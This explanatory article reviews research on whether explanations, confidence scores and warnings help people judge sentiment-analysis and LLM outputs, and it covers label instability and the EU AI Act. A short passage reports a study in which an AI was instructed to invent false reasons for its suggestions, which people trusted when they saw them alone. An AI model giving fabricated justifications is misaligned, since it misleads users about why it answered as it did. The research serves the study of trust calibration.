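People might still learn something from explanations that helps them with later messages. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested this with 32 students and a small neural network that labelled sentences from film reviews. Students studied 16 sentences with the correct labels and the network's labels, then predicted the network's labels for new sentences. They then studied the same 16 sentences with explanations and made the predictions again. The researchers balanced the network's right and wrong answers so that students couldn't do well by working out the correct label. In another version, students predicted the network's label for an edited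 version of a sentence.

Students predicted 63% of the network's labels correctly before they saw explanations. Their accuracy then changed as follows:

| Explanation | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 |
| Anchors (words that are enough to keep the label) | +1.7 |
| Most similar training example | +3.7 |
| Step-by-step edits that reverse the label | −1.9 |
| A combination of all four | +3.8 |

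All of these changes could be due to chance, and some of the gains may come from studying the examples twice. But the margins of error were about ten points or more in each direction, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful effect.

LIME did raise accuracy by 11 points when the same researchers used tables of facts about people's jobs and income. This may be because a column such as "years of education" means much the same in every row, while the effect of a word like "great" depends on the words around it. The students' ratings of the explanations didn't predict which ones would help them.

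Similar examples may be more promising than highlights. With the film review and income data combined, they raised people's accuracy on edited inputs by almost ten points. However, Hase and Bansal made twenty such comparisons, and about one would be expected to look this convincing by chance. *Proto-lm* (2023), a framework that explains a label by showing similar past cases, also helped people predict a model's sentiment labels better than a random baseline did. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes an experiment with one text task and one income task in which similar examples were the only explanations that improved people's decisions. On the income task, people with highlights did worse than people with no explanation.

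For the monsoon sentence, a tool of this kind could show the manager two or three similar messages with the model's labels. If they included "Perfect week for camping, the tent only flooded twice", and the model had labelled it positive, the manager would know what sort of message to check.

### Words that point the wrong way

Highlights can also puzzle people who look at them carefully. In reviews of car parts and electronics, "problems" is a sign of praise because people write "no more problems", while "fit" is a sign of complaint because buyers seldom mention that a product fitted. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, looked for such words in simple classifiers of Amazon reviews and tested ways of explaining them on 300 people.

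If nobody explains an odd highlight, people may invent a reason for it. Qu and colleagues mention an experiment in which researchers highlighted random words in reviews, and participants came up with incorrect explanations of why those words mattered.

In the new study, one group of 50 people saw only the puzzling words. Five other groups also had one or two of three tools. The first was a pie chart showing how many positive and negative reviews contained the word. The second listed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews. The third picked out short phrases, such as "5 minutes to install" and "broke within minutes" for the word "minutes". Participants judged which sentiment each word indicated and listed situations where a reviewer might use it that way.

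Without a tool, people judged the sentiment correctly half the time, no better than guessing. As expected, the pie chart improved their judgements, since it shows which sentiment is more common. But it didn't help them think of valid situations, and they didn't find it more helpful or trustworthy than having no tool. The full reviews took longer to read and, on their own, didn't improve judgements of sentiment. The phrases improved both the judgements and the situations people listed. People did best overall with the pie chart and either the phrases or the reviews.

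Participants also judged whether an AI system should treat the word as strong evidence. The right answer was always "yes", so a tool that made people agree with everything would have scored perfectly. The lists of situations are better evidence of understanding, because nobody can produce a valid list just by agreeing.

The study shows that an explanation can work when it answers a specific question people have. The manager who sees "monsoon" in dark red has the same kind of question. A company can't search the training data of a closed LLM, but it can search its own messages for "monsoon" and list the labels the model gave them. If the model had labelled even happy guests' messages negative, the manager would know that the word alone was causing the wrong labels. This goes beyond the experiment, in which Qu and colleagues didn't ask anyone to catch a wrong label.

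### Reasons written by language models

The sentiment experiments by Bansal, Hase, Qu and their colleagues all used models far smaller than today's LLMs. Most research on explanations written by LLMs uses tasks other than sentiment, such as exam questions and moral judgements, so its results apply to sentiment only as far as the tasks are alike. One difference is that a manager can form an opinion of a customer's message by reading it, whereas many people can't check the answer to a physics problem.

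For *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems that participants would struggle to check. High school graduates saw eight questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Four answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

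| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |

The paper concludes that one-sided reasons and full reasoning persuade people to accept answers regardless of whether they are correct. Its figures only partly support this. One-sided reasons raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points and of wrong answers by about 4, while full reasoning left acceptance of wrong answers unchanged. People made somewhat better decisions with every kind of explanation than with the answer alone. Each group had only 25 people, who judged four wrong answers each, so differences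 of 4 or 7 points in acceptance of wrong answers could easily be due to chance.

Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and made the correct decision 56% of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and were correct 67% of the time. They seem to have treated muddled reasoning as a warning, which fits the idea that the explanation of a wrong answer should look wrong. They rarely got such a warning from the one-sided reasons, which a different model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. Participants found 83% of these reasons helpful.

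Other experiments have had mixed results on whether written explanations help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and people took longer to decide without being more accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found better results on law school admission questions. People who saw LLM-written explanations agreed with 89% of the AI's correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest among four kinds of support, which included explanations by experts.

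Explanations may have helped with the logic questions because a reader can check each step of an argument against the question. An explanation of irony could help in the same way if it included the clash between the praise and the rain. But if a model took the monsoon sentence literally, its explanation would probably not mention the rain. It might cite the phrase "great idea" and the pleasures of travel, and the reader would have to notice that the rain was missing.

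Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found that people are bad at noticing omissions, though their experiment was about moral judgements. Each of 800 people saw a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's step-by-step reasoning about whether it was morally acceptable. The researchers had removed a necessary step from some explanations and added a contradiction or an invented detail to others. Participants decided whether the reasoning contained an error and rated their agreement with the judgement and their trust in the system from 1 to 7.

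| Reasoning | Participants who reported an error | Missed the error and still gave a rating of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 15.5% | (no error to miss) |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 35% to 42% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 11% to 14% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 9% to 12% |

The ranges in the last column come from cases where the AI's moral judgement was right and cases where it was wrong. Elsewhere the paper gives 27.5%, 14.5% and 13.0% for the same three errors, and each figure falls outside its corresponding range. Omissions are clearly the worst in both sets of figures.

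People also seem to have judged the reasoning by its conclusion. When the reasoning was intact, 4% of participants reported an error if the AI's judgement was right, but 27% did if it was wrong. They noticed 55% of contradictions in the reasoning for right judgements and 82% of those in the reasoning for wrong ones. A manager who agrees with the label "positive" for the monsoon sentence is therefore unlikely to notice that the explanation never mentions the monsoon. The manager will probably also be less alert than these participants, because the researchers had asked them directly whether there was an error.

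Participants also reported fewer errors when explanations sounded confident. They reported an error in 50% of explanations with words like "perhaps" but in only 41% of those with words like "definitely", though they trusted both kinds about equally. These averages appear to include the intact explanations, so the confident wording may have led participants to raise fewer false alarms as well as to miss real errors.

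A false explanation is especially hard to recognise when there is nothing to compare it with. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu et al., 2024), 99 people imagined they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI's help. Some of the AI's suggestions came with reasons that the researchers had told it to make up. Participants reported trusting these suggestions as much as the others when they saw them one at a time, but ranked them lower when they saw several side by side. Sentiment tools normally show only one explanation per message, so their users can't make this comparison.

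### Confidence, counterarguments and warnings

Showing the model's confidence has the best support from sentiment tasks. In the experiment with beer reviews, the AI's confidence was above about 89% on half of the 50 reviews, and only one of its eight errors was among them. Someone who accepted those 25 labels and judged the other 25 reviews alone, with the 82% accuracy of people who had no AI, would get 24 of the first half and about 20.5 of the second right, or 89% in total. This assumes that the less certain reviews weren't harder for people. Participants who saw the labels and confidence also achieved 89%, so the highlights had to improve on what this simple rule could already achieve. Some participants did use such a rule, typically with a threshold between 80% and 90%.

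This result has two limitations. The transformer's own confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, so the researchers first had to correct it using other labelled reviews. They also had no group that saw labels without confidence, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the confidence figures. Palod and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such figures helped people judge when to trust a model but didn't make their decisions more accurate. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises several experiments with LLMs, which had mixed results. Signs of uncertainty reduced reliance on wrong answers in some studies, but marking individual uncertain words often slowed people down and didn't reliably improve their decisions. A few confident errors can also make people doubt confidence figures for a long time afterwards.

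On the exam questions, people who saw reasons for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, but highlights for both labels didn't make people more accurate on beer or book reviews. The adaptive version made people less willing to accept uncertain labels, as Bansal and colleagues had intended, but their decisions were no better overall. Counterarguments help only if they are more convincing when the label is wrong than when it is right. The AI had labelled 18 of the 25 less certain beer reviews correctly, so a person who became equally sceptical of all 25 would reverse more right labels than wrong ones.

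A company could also warn people about a system's weaknesses before they use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such a warning on 418 people in Britain, using an AI that checks for skin cancer. Participants saw 15 pictures of skin lesions, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. Beforehand, one group saw no examples of the AI's predictions, while others saw confident predictions, uncertain ones or both. Another group saw both kinds and was also warned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction.

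The warning had an inconsistent effect on how much people trusted individual predictions, compared with seeing no examples, and no reliable effect on their trust in the system as a whole. Their trust didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases either, perhaps because they never found out which predictions were right.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced their trust more than anything they had learned beforehand, but this is less certain than it sounds. The cases accounted for 6.4% of the variation in people's trust in individual predictions, and the introductions for another 5.4%. The gap was large, about 31% against 3%, only when the researchers measured how far each person's trust was from the AI's performance, mostly on the cases that person had seen. That distance can differ between sets of cases even if people notice no difference between them.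 If the AI was right on 70% of one set and 80% of another, and everyone gave a trust rating of 70, the distance would be 0 for the first set and 10 for the second.

Participants in this experiment rated their trust but didn't have to accept or reject any predictions, so a warning might still affect what people do. The obvious warning for a sentiment system is that it often misses sarcasm, but a manager can't act on that without reading the messages.

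Some designs ask people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite research in which this reduced reliance on wrong advice, even when explanations were available. A manager who reads the airport message before seeing the label "positive" would probably notice the sarcasm, with no highlight to draw attention away from it. But reading every message would defeat the purpose of the system, so a company could use this design only for a small share, such as those the model labels with low confidence.

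## Accuracy and explainability in deployed systems

A company can use a sentiment system that labels 95 out of 100 messages correctly without knowing why the system chose any particular label. People call this a gap between accuracy and explainability, but they use the phrase for three different complaints. Some mean that the more accurate kinds of model are harder to explain. Others mean that a high score doesn't show whether a model gets its answers right for the right reasons. Others mean that many products show a label without a reason. A developer could address the third complaint in a few minutes by changing the prompt to ask for reasons, but those reasons might be false, and the model would be no easier to understand.

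### Whether more accurate models are harder to explain

Accuracy on film reviews has risen as models have become harder to inspect. *Sentiment Analysis on Movie Reviews* reports about 82% for early classifiers based only on which words a review contained, 94% to 97% for transformers, and 97% to 98% for LLMs. A person could add up an early classifier's word weights by hand, but nobody can do anything similar with the billions of parameters in an LLM.

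Weitl-Harms and Hastings (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment*, compared the main kinds of system on the same texts. Students had picked five words to describe a piece of software, and most had explained their choices. One program was a framework for building games, and the other gave ranchers advice about grasshoppers. Three people, including the two researchers, scored each student's answers from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive). The table shows how closely each system's scores followed theirs, where 1 would be a perfect correlation:

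| System | Game framework (50 students) | Grasshopper program (56 students) |
|---|---|---|
| VADER, a word list with some rules | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Twitter-RoBERTa, a fine-tuned transformer | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o, an LLM | 0.97 | 0.94 |

The paper also says that the two older tools produced no "statistically significant results". This is misleading, because the test checks whether a tool's average score differs from people's, and these tools' averages did differ significantly. The correlations are better evidence, but they may understate how well fine-tuning works, since Twitter-RoBERTa was trained on tweets and not on survey answers like these.

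An earlier analysis of the game data used a word list, a simpler method whose mistakes are easier to explain. One student chose the word "fun" and explained that it was fun to "problem solve" and find out why a ship in the game wasn't behaving. The program gave this a slightly negative score, −0.083, because words like "problem" and "not" outweighed "fun" and "solve". This fully and faithfully explains the mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake easy to fix. If the developer deletes "problem" from the list, the program will miss students who write that the software has a problem.

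In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. One example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether someone will be rearrested. It needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person, but a model with three rules about age and past crimes is about as accurate. Another is a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more from interpretable models, which helped it find and correct mistakes in the data.

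Rudin makes this claim mainly about tables whose columns have clear meanings. A word's effect depends much more on its context, so the claim is weaker for sentiment. The figures above suggest that moving from word lists to neural networks does make judgements more accurate but harder to explain.

It is still worth checking in each case whether an interpretable model is accurate enough. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposal that, for decisions that deeply affect people's lives, nobody should use a black box unless they can prove that no interpretable model is about as accurate. Sorting holiday complaints isn't that serious, but the travel company could make the same comparison by running a simple classifier and an LLM on a few hundred of its own messages. If nearly all its customers complain bluntly, the simple classifier might do almost as well as the LLM.

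The trade-off is much less clear between fine-tuned transformers and LLMs, which had almost the same average score in the comparison by Piccolo and colleagues. A company that replaces its own fine-tuned classifier with a closed LLM may therefore gain little accuracy, and it loses access to the activations and to methods such as integrated gradients. It gains written reasons, but these may not be faithful.

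### What an average hides

Suppose 95% of the travel company's messages are plain and 5% are ironic, and a model labels 98% of the plain ones and 40% of the ironic ones correctly. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951, or 95.1%. For 1,000 messages:

| Messages | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 950 | 931 | 19 |
| Ironic | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 951 | 49 |

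The ironic messages make up a twentieth of the total but account for three-fifths of the errors. Another model that was right 95.1% of the time on both ironic and non-ironic messages would misread only two or three of the ironic ones, yet a supplier's brochure would list the same overall accuracy for both models.

The average also gives developers little reason to work on irony. Raising accuracy on ironic messages from 40% to 60% produces about ten more correct labels per thousand messages, but so does raising accuracy on plain messages from 98% to 99%, which is probably much easier.

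The overall accuracy figure applies only while the mix of messages stays the same. In a week of cancelled flights, when the company most needs to find its angry customers, the share of ironic messages might rise to 20%. The same model's accuracy would then fall to 0.80 × 0.98 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.864, or 86.4%. Of every thousand messages, it would misread 120 ironic ones instead of 30.

A company can't easily measure a model's accuracy on ironic messages with a random sample. A sample of 200 messages would contain about ten ironic ones, and a model with a true accuracy of 40% on such messages could easily get two or six of them right. Somebody has to collect ironic messages on purpose and report the score on them separately.

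Even separate scores don't show what led to the answers. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to approximate COMPAS's predictions. That model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only things like age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. Two models can make nearly the same predictions from different information. For example, one might react only to "monsoon" while the other picks up the irony.

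### From message to dashboard

An invented example shows how much information a typical system could throw away. A customer answers an email about a cancelled flight with "Lovely, another night on the airport floor". The company's software removes the earlier email, the signature and the booking details to save money and protect the customer's privacy. The model receives only the seven-word reply, which doesn't mention that the flight was cancelled.

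Suppose a system prompts a language model for a one-word sentiment label, without a reason. The model gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 and "negative" 0.40, and the software stores "positive" with a message number and a date. The database then contains no reason for the label, and nothing to distinguish it from one with a probability of 0.99.

Two other programs then use the label. One puts negative messages in a queue for staff and answers positive ones with an automatic thank-you. The other counts the labels and shows on a dashboard that 70% of this week's messages were positive. The original messages are still in an archive, but people looking at the percentage have no particular reason to read them.

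Few people can notice when the model labels a complaint "positive". The staff read only the negative queue, and the analyst sees only totals. The developer gets an alert if the model returns a label that isn't permitted, but "positive" is permitted. The customer may guess what happened when the thank-you arrives, but the company finds out only if the customer writes again.

Some misreadings do less harm to the dashboard than to the queue. If the model mislabels about the same share of messages every week, the percentage will be wrong but will still rise and fall when it should. That share won't stay steady if irony becomes more common, as it might after the cancelled flights, and customers could then get angrier while the dashboard shows little change.

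Much of the lost information is easy to keep. The software could store the probabilities, the prompt and the model version with each label, along with a link to the text. Somebody could also read a random sample of the messages that the model labelled positive. If there are 700 of these, including the 30 misread ironic messages from the example, a sample of 50 has about an 89% chance of including at least one of the 30.

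Written explanations are also cheap to generate, though checking whether they are true would be expensive. In the study by Weitl-Harms and Hastings, GPT-4o-mini's scores, confidence ratings and explanations came to about 89 tokens per student. At the 2025 price of $0.60 per million output tokens, a million such responses would cost about $54.

Cost alone doesn't explain why users often aren't shown the reasons for a label. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a 2020 survey which found that organisations often used explanations internally to find faults but didn't show them to users. This may be sensible for sentiment systems, because a developer can test an explanation on many messages, while a busy employee who reads one persuasive reason may accept a wrong label.

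### When the same text gets different labels

An explanation is also less useful if the label would have been different a minute later. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2025), in *An overview of model uncertainty and variability in LLM-based sentiment analysis*, asked GPT-4o to score one restaurant review 100 times on a scale from 0 (entirely negative) to 1 (entirely positive). The reviewer praised the food and the service but complained about the price of the wine and, at length, about a noisy table of Americans. With the temperature at 1, which allows random variation, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues got these scores:

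| Score | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of runs | 3 | 3 | 63 | 8 | 18 | 1 | 4 |

How much this matters depends on where a company draws the line between labels, which can make the same answers from the model look unstable or almost perfectly stable. Messerschmidt and colleagues counted scores up to 0.4 as negative and scores above 0.6 as positive, which makes the review negative in 69 runs and neutral in 31. Weitl-Harms and Hastings counted only scores below 0.35 as negative and scores from 0.35 to 0.65 as neutral. With their limits, the review is neutral in 97 runs and negative in 3.

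At temperature 0, which should remove this variation, the scores still ranged surprisingly widely, from 0.3 to 0.6, although 71% of them were now 0.4. Tiny rounding differences between runs can change the model's answer when two answers are almost equally likely, but 0.6 had come up in only 4 of 100 runs at temperature 1, so it was far from tied with the most likely score. The study doesn't establish the cause. A company would benefit from testing whether a setting makes its labels repeatable before relying on it.

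One mixed review can't show how common such variation is. Weitl-Harms and Hastings ran GPT-4o three times on the answers about the game framework, and the scores from any two runs had a correlation of 0.90 to 0.92, so the model ranked the students in much the same, but not identical, order each time. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite other research which found that accuracy could vary by up to 10% between identical runs, even with settings meant to prevent it.

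Small changes in a sentiment score can have large effects when a program acts on it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues imagined a bank that buys shares when a headline scores above 0.6, sells when it scores below 0.4, and otherwise does nothing. In 100 runs, GPT-4o scored the invented headline "Central bank hints at surprise rate cut next quarter" between 0.40 and 0.80, averaging 0.67. The bank would have bought in some runs, done nothing in others, and never sold.

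The wording of the prompt can also change the result. The researchers asked another model, Mixtral 8x22B, to judge every review of a London restaurant twice, once with a label and once with a score. Some reviews it labelled negative got fairly high scores, and some it labelled positive got low ones. But both prompts ran at temperature 1, so chance could account for part of the mismatch.

A new version of the model is a bigger problem for anyone who follows a trend. If the provider replaces the model on a Monday and the new one labels more messages neutral, the dashboard will show fewer unhappy customers from then on, and an analyst might credit the company's new refund policy. To guard against this, the company can keep a few hundred old messages and have every new version relabel them before it labels live ones. Since the messages are the same, any shift in their labels comes from the model.

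Another common remedy is to run the model several times and take the most frequent label. This makes labels more stable but not more accurate. If a model wrongly labels a sarcastic message positive in 80% of runs, the majority label from five independent runs will be positive about 94% of the time.

A customer who complains about an unstable label deserves to know that another run might well have produced a different label. This would probably be missing from the model's written reason.

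### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Many companies would like a model to handle the easy messages and pass the difficult ones to staff. Weitl-Harms and Hastings asked most of their LLMs to rate their confidence in each score as low, medium or high. For the game framework, GPT-4 and GPT-4o reported high confidence on 42 of the 50 students' answers and medium confidence on the other eight. They suggest that people would probably need to review only a few cases, but say this needs more research.

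That conclusion relies on how often the models were confident, when the important figure is how often they were right when confident. Suppose the travel company's model has high confidence on 840 of its 1,000 messages, and staff read the other 160 and correct every error they find. The model made 49 errors in total. Two invented cases show what could happen:

| | Errors staff correct | Errors that remain | Final accuracy |
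|---|---|---|---|
| Most errors have lower confidence | 40 | 9 | 99.1% |
| Confidence has nothing to do with errors | 8 | 41 | 95.9% |

The share of confident answers is 84% in both rows. In the second row, the company could have chosen the 160 messages by lottery.

Irony could produce an even worse result. In the examples that Weitl-Harms and Hastings print, medium confidence tends to go with mixed answers, such as one from a student who found the software both fun and confusing. But the wording of a sarcastic message often doesn't look mixed. If a model interprets "Lovely" literally, nothing obvious would lower its confidence in the label, and all 30 misread ironic messages could end up among the 840 that nobody reads.

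The study provides little evidence about such messages. The researchers say sarcasm is unlikely in this kind of survey, because students choose from a fixed list of words and then explain their choices. The answers were also mostly favourable, with 38 of the 50 students positive about the game framework overall, nine neutral and three negative. GPT-4o classified 94% of them correctly, but a program that always answered "positive" would have been right 76% of the time. Three negative answers are too few to show how well the model recognises unhappy people, let alone how confident it is when it misses them.

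The ratings also differ between models. On the same 50 answers, Claude 3.5 reported high confidence on 31, medium on eight and low on 11. A rule that sends everything below "high" to people would give them eight answers to read with GPT-4o and 19 with Claude 3.5, although the two models' scores followed the human ones almost equally well. (The paper's discussion also gives the 84% figure for GPT-4o-mini in one place, but its results show high confidence on 32 of 50, or 64%.)

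Confidence ratings even differ between runs of one model. GPT-4o gave the same confidence in all three runs for 39 of the 50 students, but for only 155 of the 250 chosen words when it rated each word separately. Whether a person reads a particular message could therefore depend on chance.

The researchers say they trust a score more when several LLMs agree on it and all report high confidence. But LLMs' mistakes aren't independent, especially when the models come from the same company, as some of these did.

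A company can use a model's confidence to decide which messages staff should read, once it has measured how often the model is wrong at each level of confidence. To do this, staff would label a random sample of messages at every level, including the highest, and count the model's errors. If they check 300 high-confidence messages and find no errors, the true error rate in that group is probably below 1% (statisticians divide 3 by the number checked to get this limit). They should also check a separate sample of messages they know to be ironic, because 300 random messages would contain only about 15. A numerical probability is more practical than the word "high" because a company that can read only 5% of its messages can pick the 5% with the lowest probabilities. If a model instead puts 84% of messages in one confidence category, the company can't use confidence to choose among them.

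### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act treats a typed complaint very differently from a spoken one. It defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, which includes faces, voices and gestures. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, explain that judging emotion from the content of a written text falls outside this definition. Judging it from the way somebody types, such as the rhythm of the keystrokes, falls inside. In practice, the rules look like this:

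| What the system judges | Position under the Act |
|---|---|
| The words of a customer's message | Not emotion recognition |
| A customer's voice or typing rhythm | Legal, but high-risk |
| An employee's voice or face | Banned, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons |
| The words of an employee's message | Outside the ban, but possibly high-risk for other reasons |

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include an illustrative example close to the travel company's system. A call centre analyses the tone, pitch and volume of customers' voices to measure satisfaction and to decide when an angry caller should speak to a person. That system is high-risk, a legal category that brings duties such as human oversight. A system that did the same job with typed messages would not count as emotion recognition, and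 presumably neither would one that transcribed calls and analysed only the words.

A system that infers emotions from biometric data legally counts as emotion recognition even if its output is called "sentiment" or "attitude". The European Commission gives the example of a system that finds an "angry attitude" in such data. The Commission's concerns about the technology include its limited reliability and the fact that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Sarcasm in an email raises the same concerns. The exemption for text depends on the type of data, so it does not imply that judgements from text are more trustworthy.

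A system that analyses text can still be high-risk if an employer uses it to manage staff. Suppose the travel company calculates the average sentiment of the customers each employee deals with and uses it in pay reviews. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system may be high-risk if its output heavily influences how an employer evaluates workers, even when a manager formally makes the decision. An employee who handles cancelled flights would have good reason to ask how the system treats sarcasm, since misread messages could affect their pay.

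These duties don't apply yet because an amending law of July 2026 postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for this group of high-risk systems as 2 December 2027. The Commission published draft guidelines on the category in May 2026, and neither set of guidelines is binding.

The Act separates telling people about a system from explaining its decisions. Article 50(3) requires companies that use emotion recognition to inform the people they analyse, but the rule covers only biometric systems. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of certain high-risk systems has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also entitles people to meaningful information about the logic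 of fully automated decisions with such effects.

An employee who lost a bonus because of sentiment scores might be able to use these rights. The customer on the airport floor probably couldn't, because the system that processed the message isn't high-risk and failing to phone a customer is unlikely to count as a significant decision.
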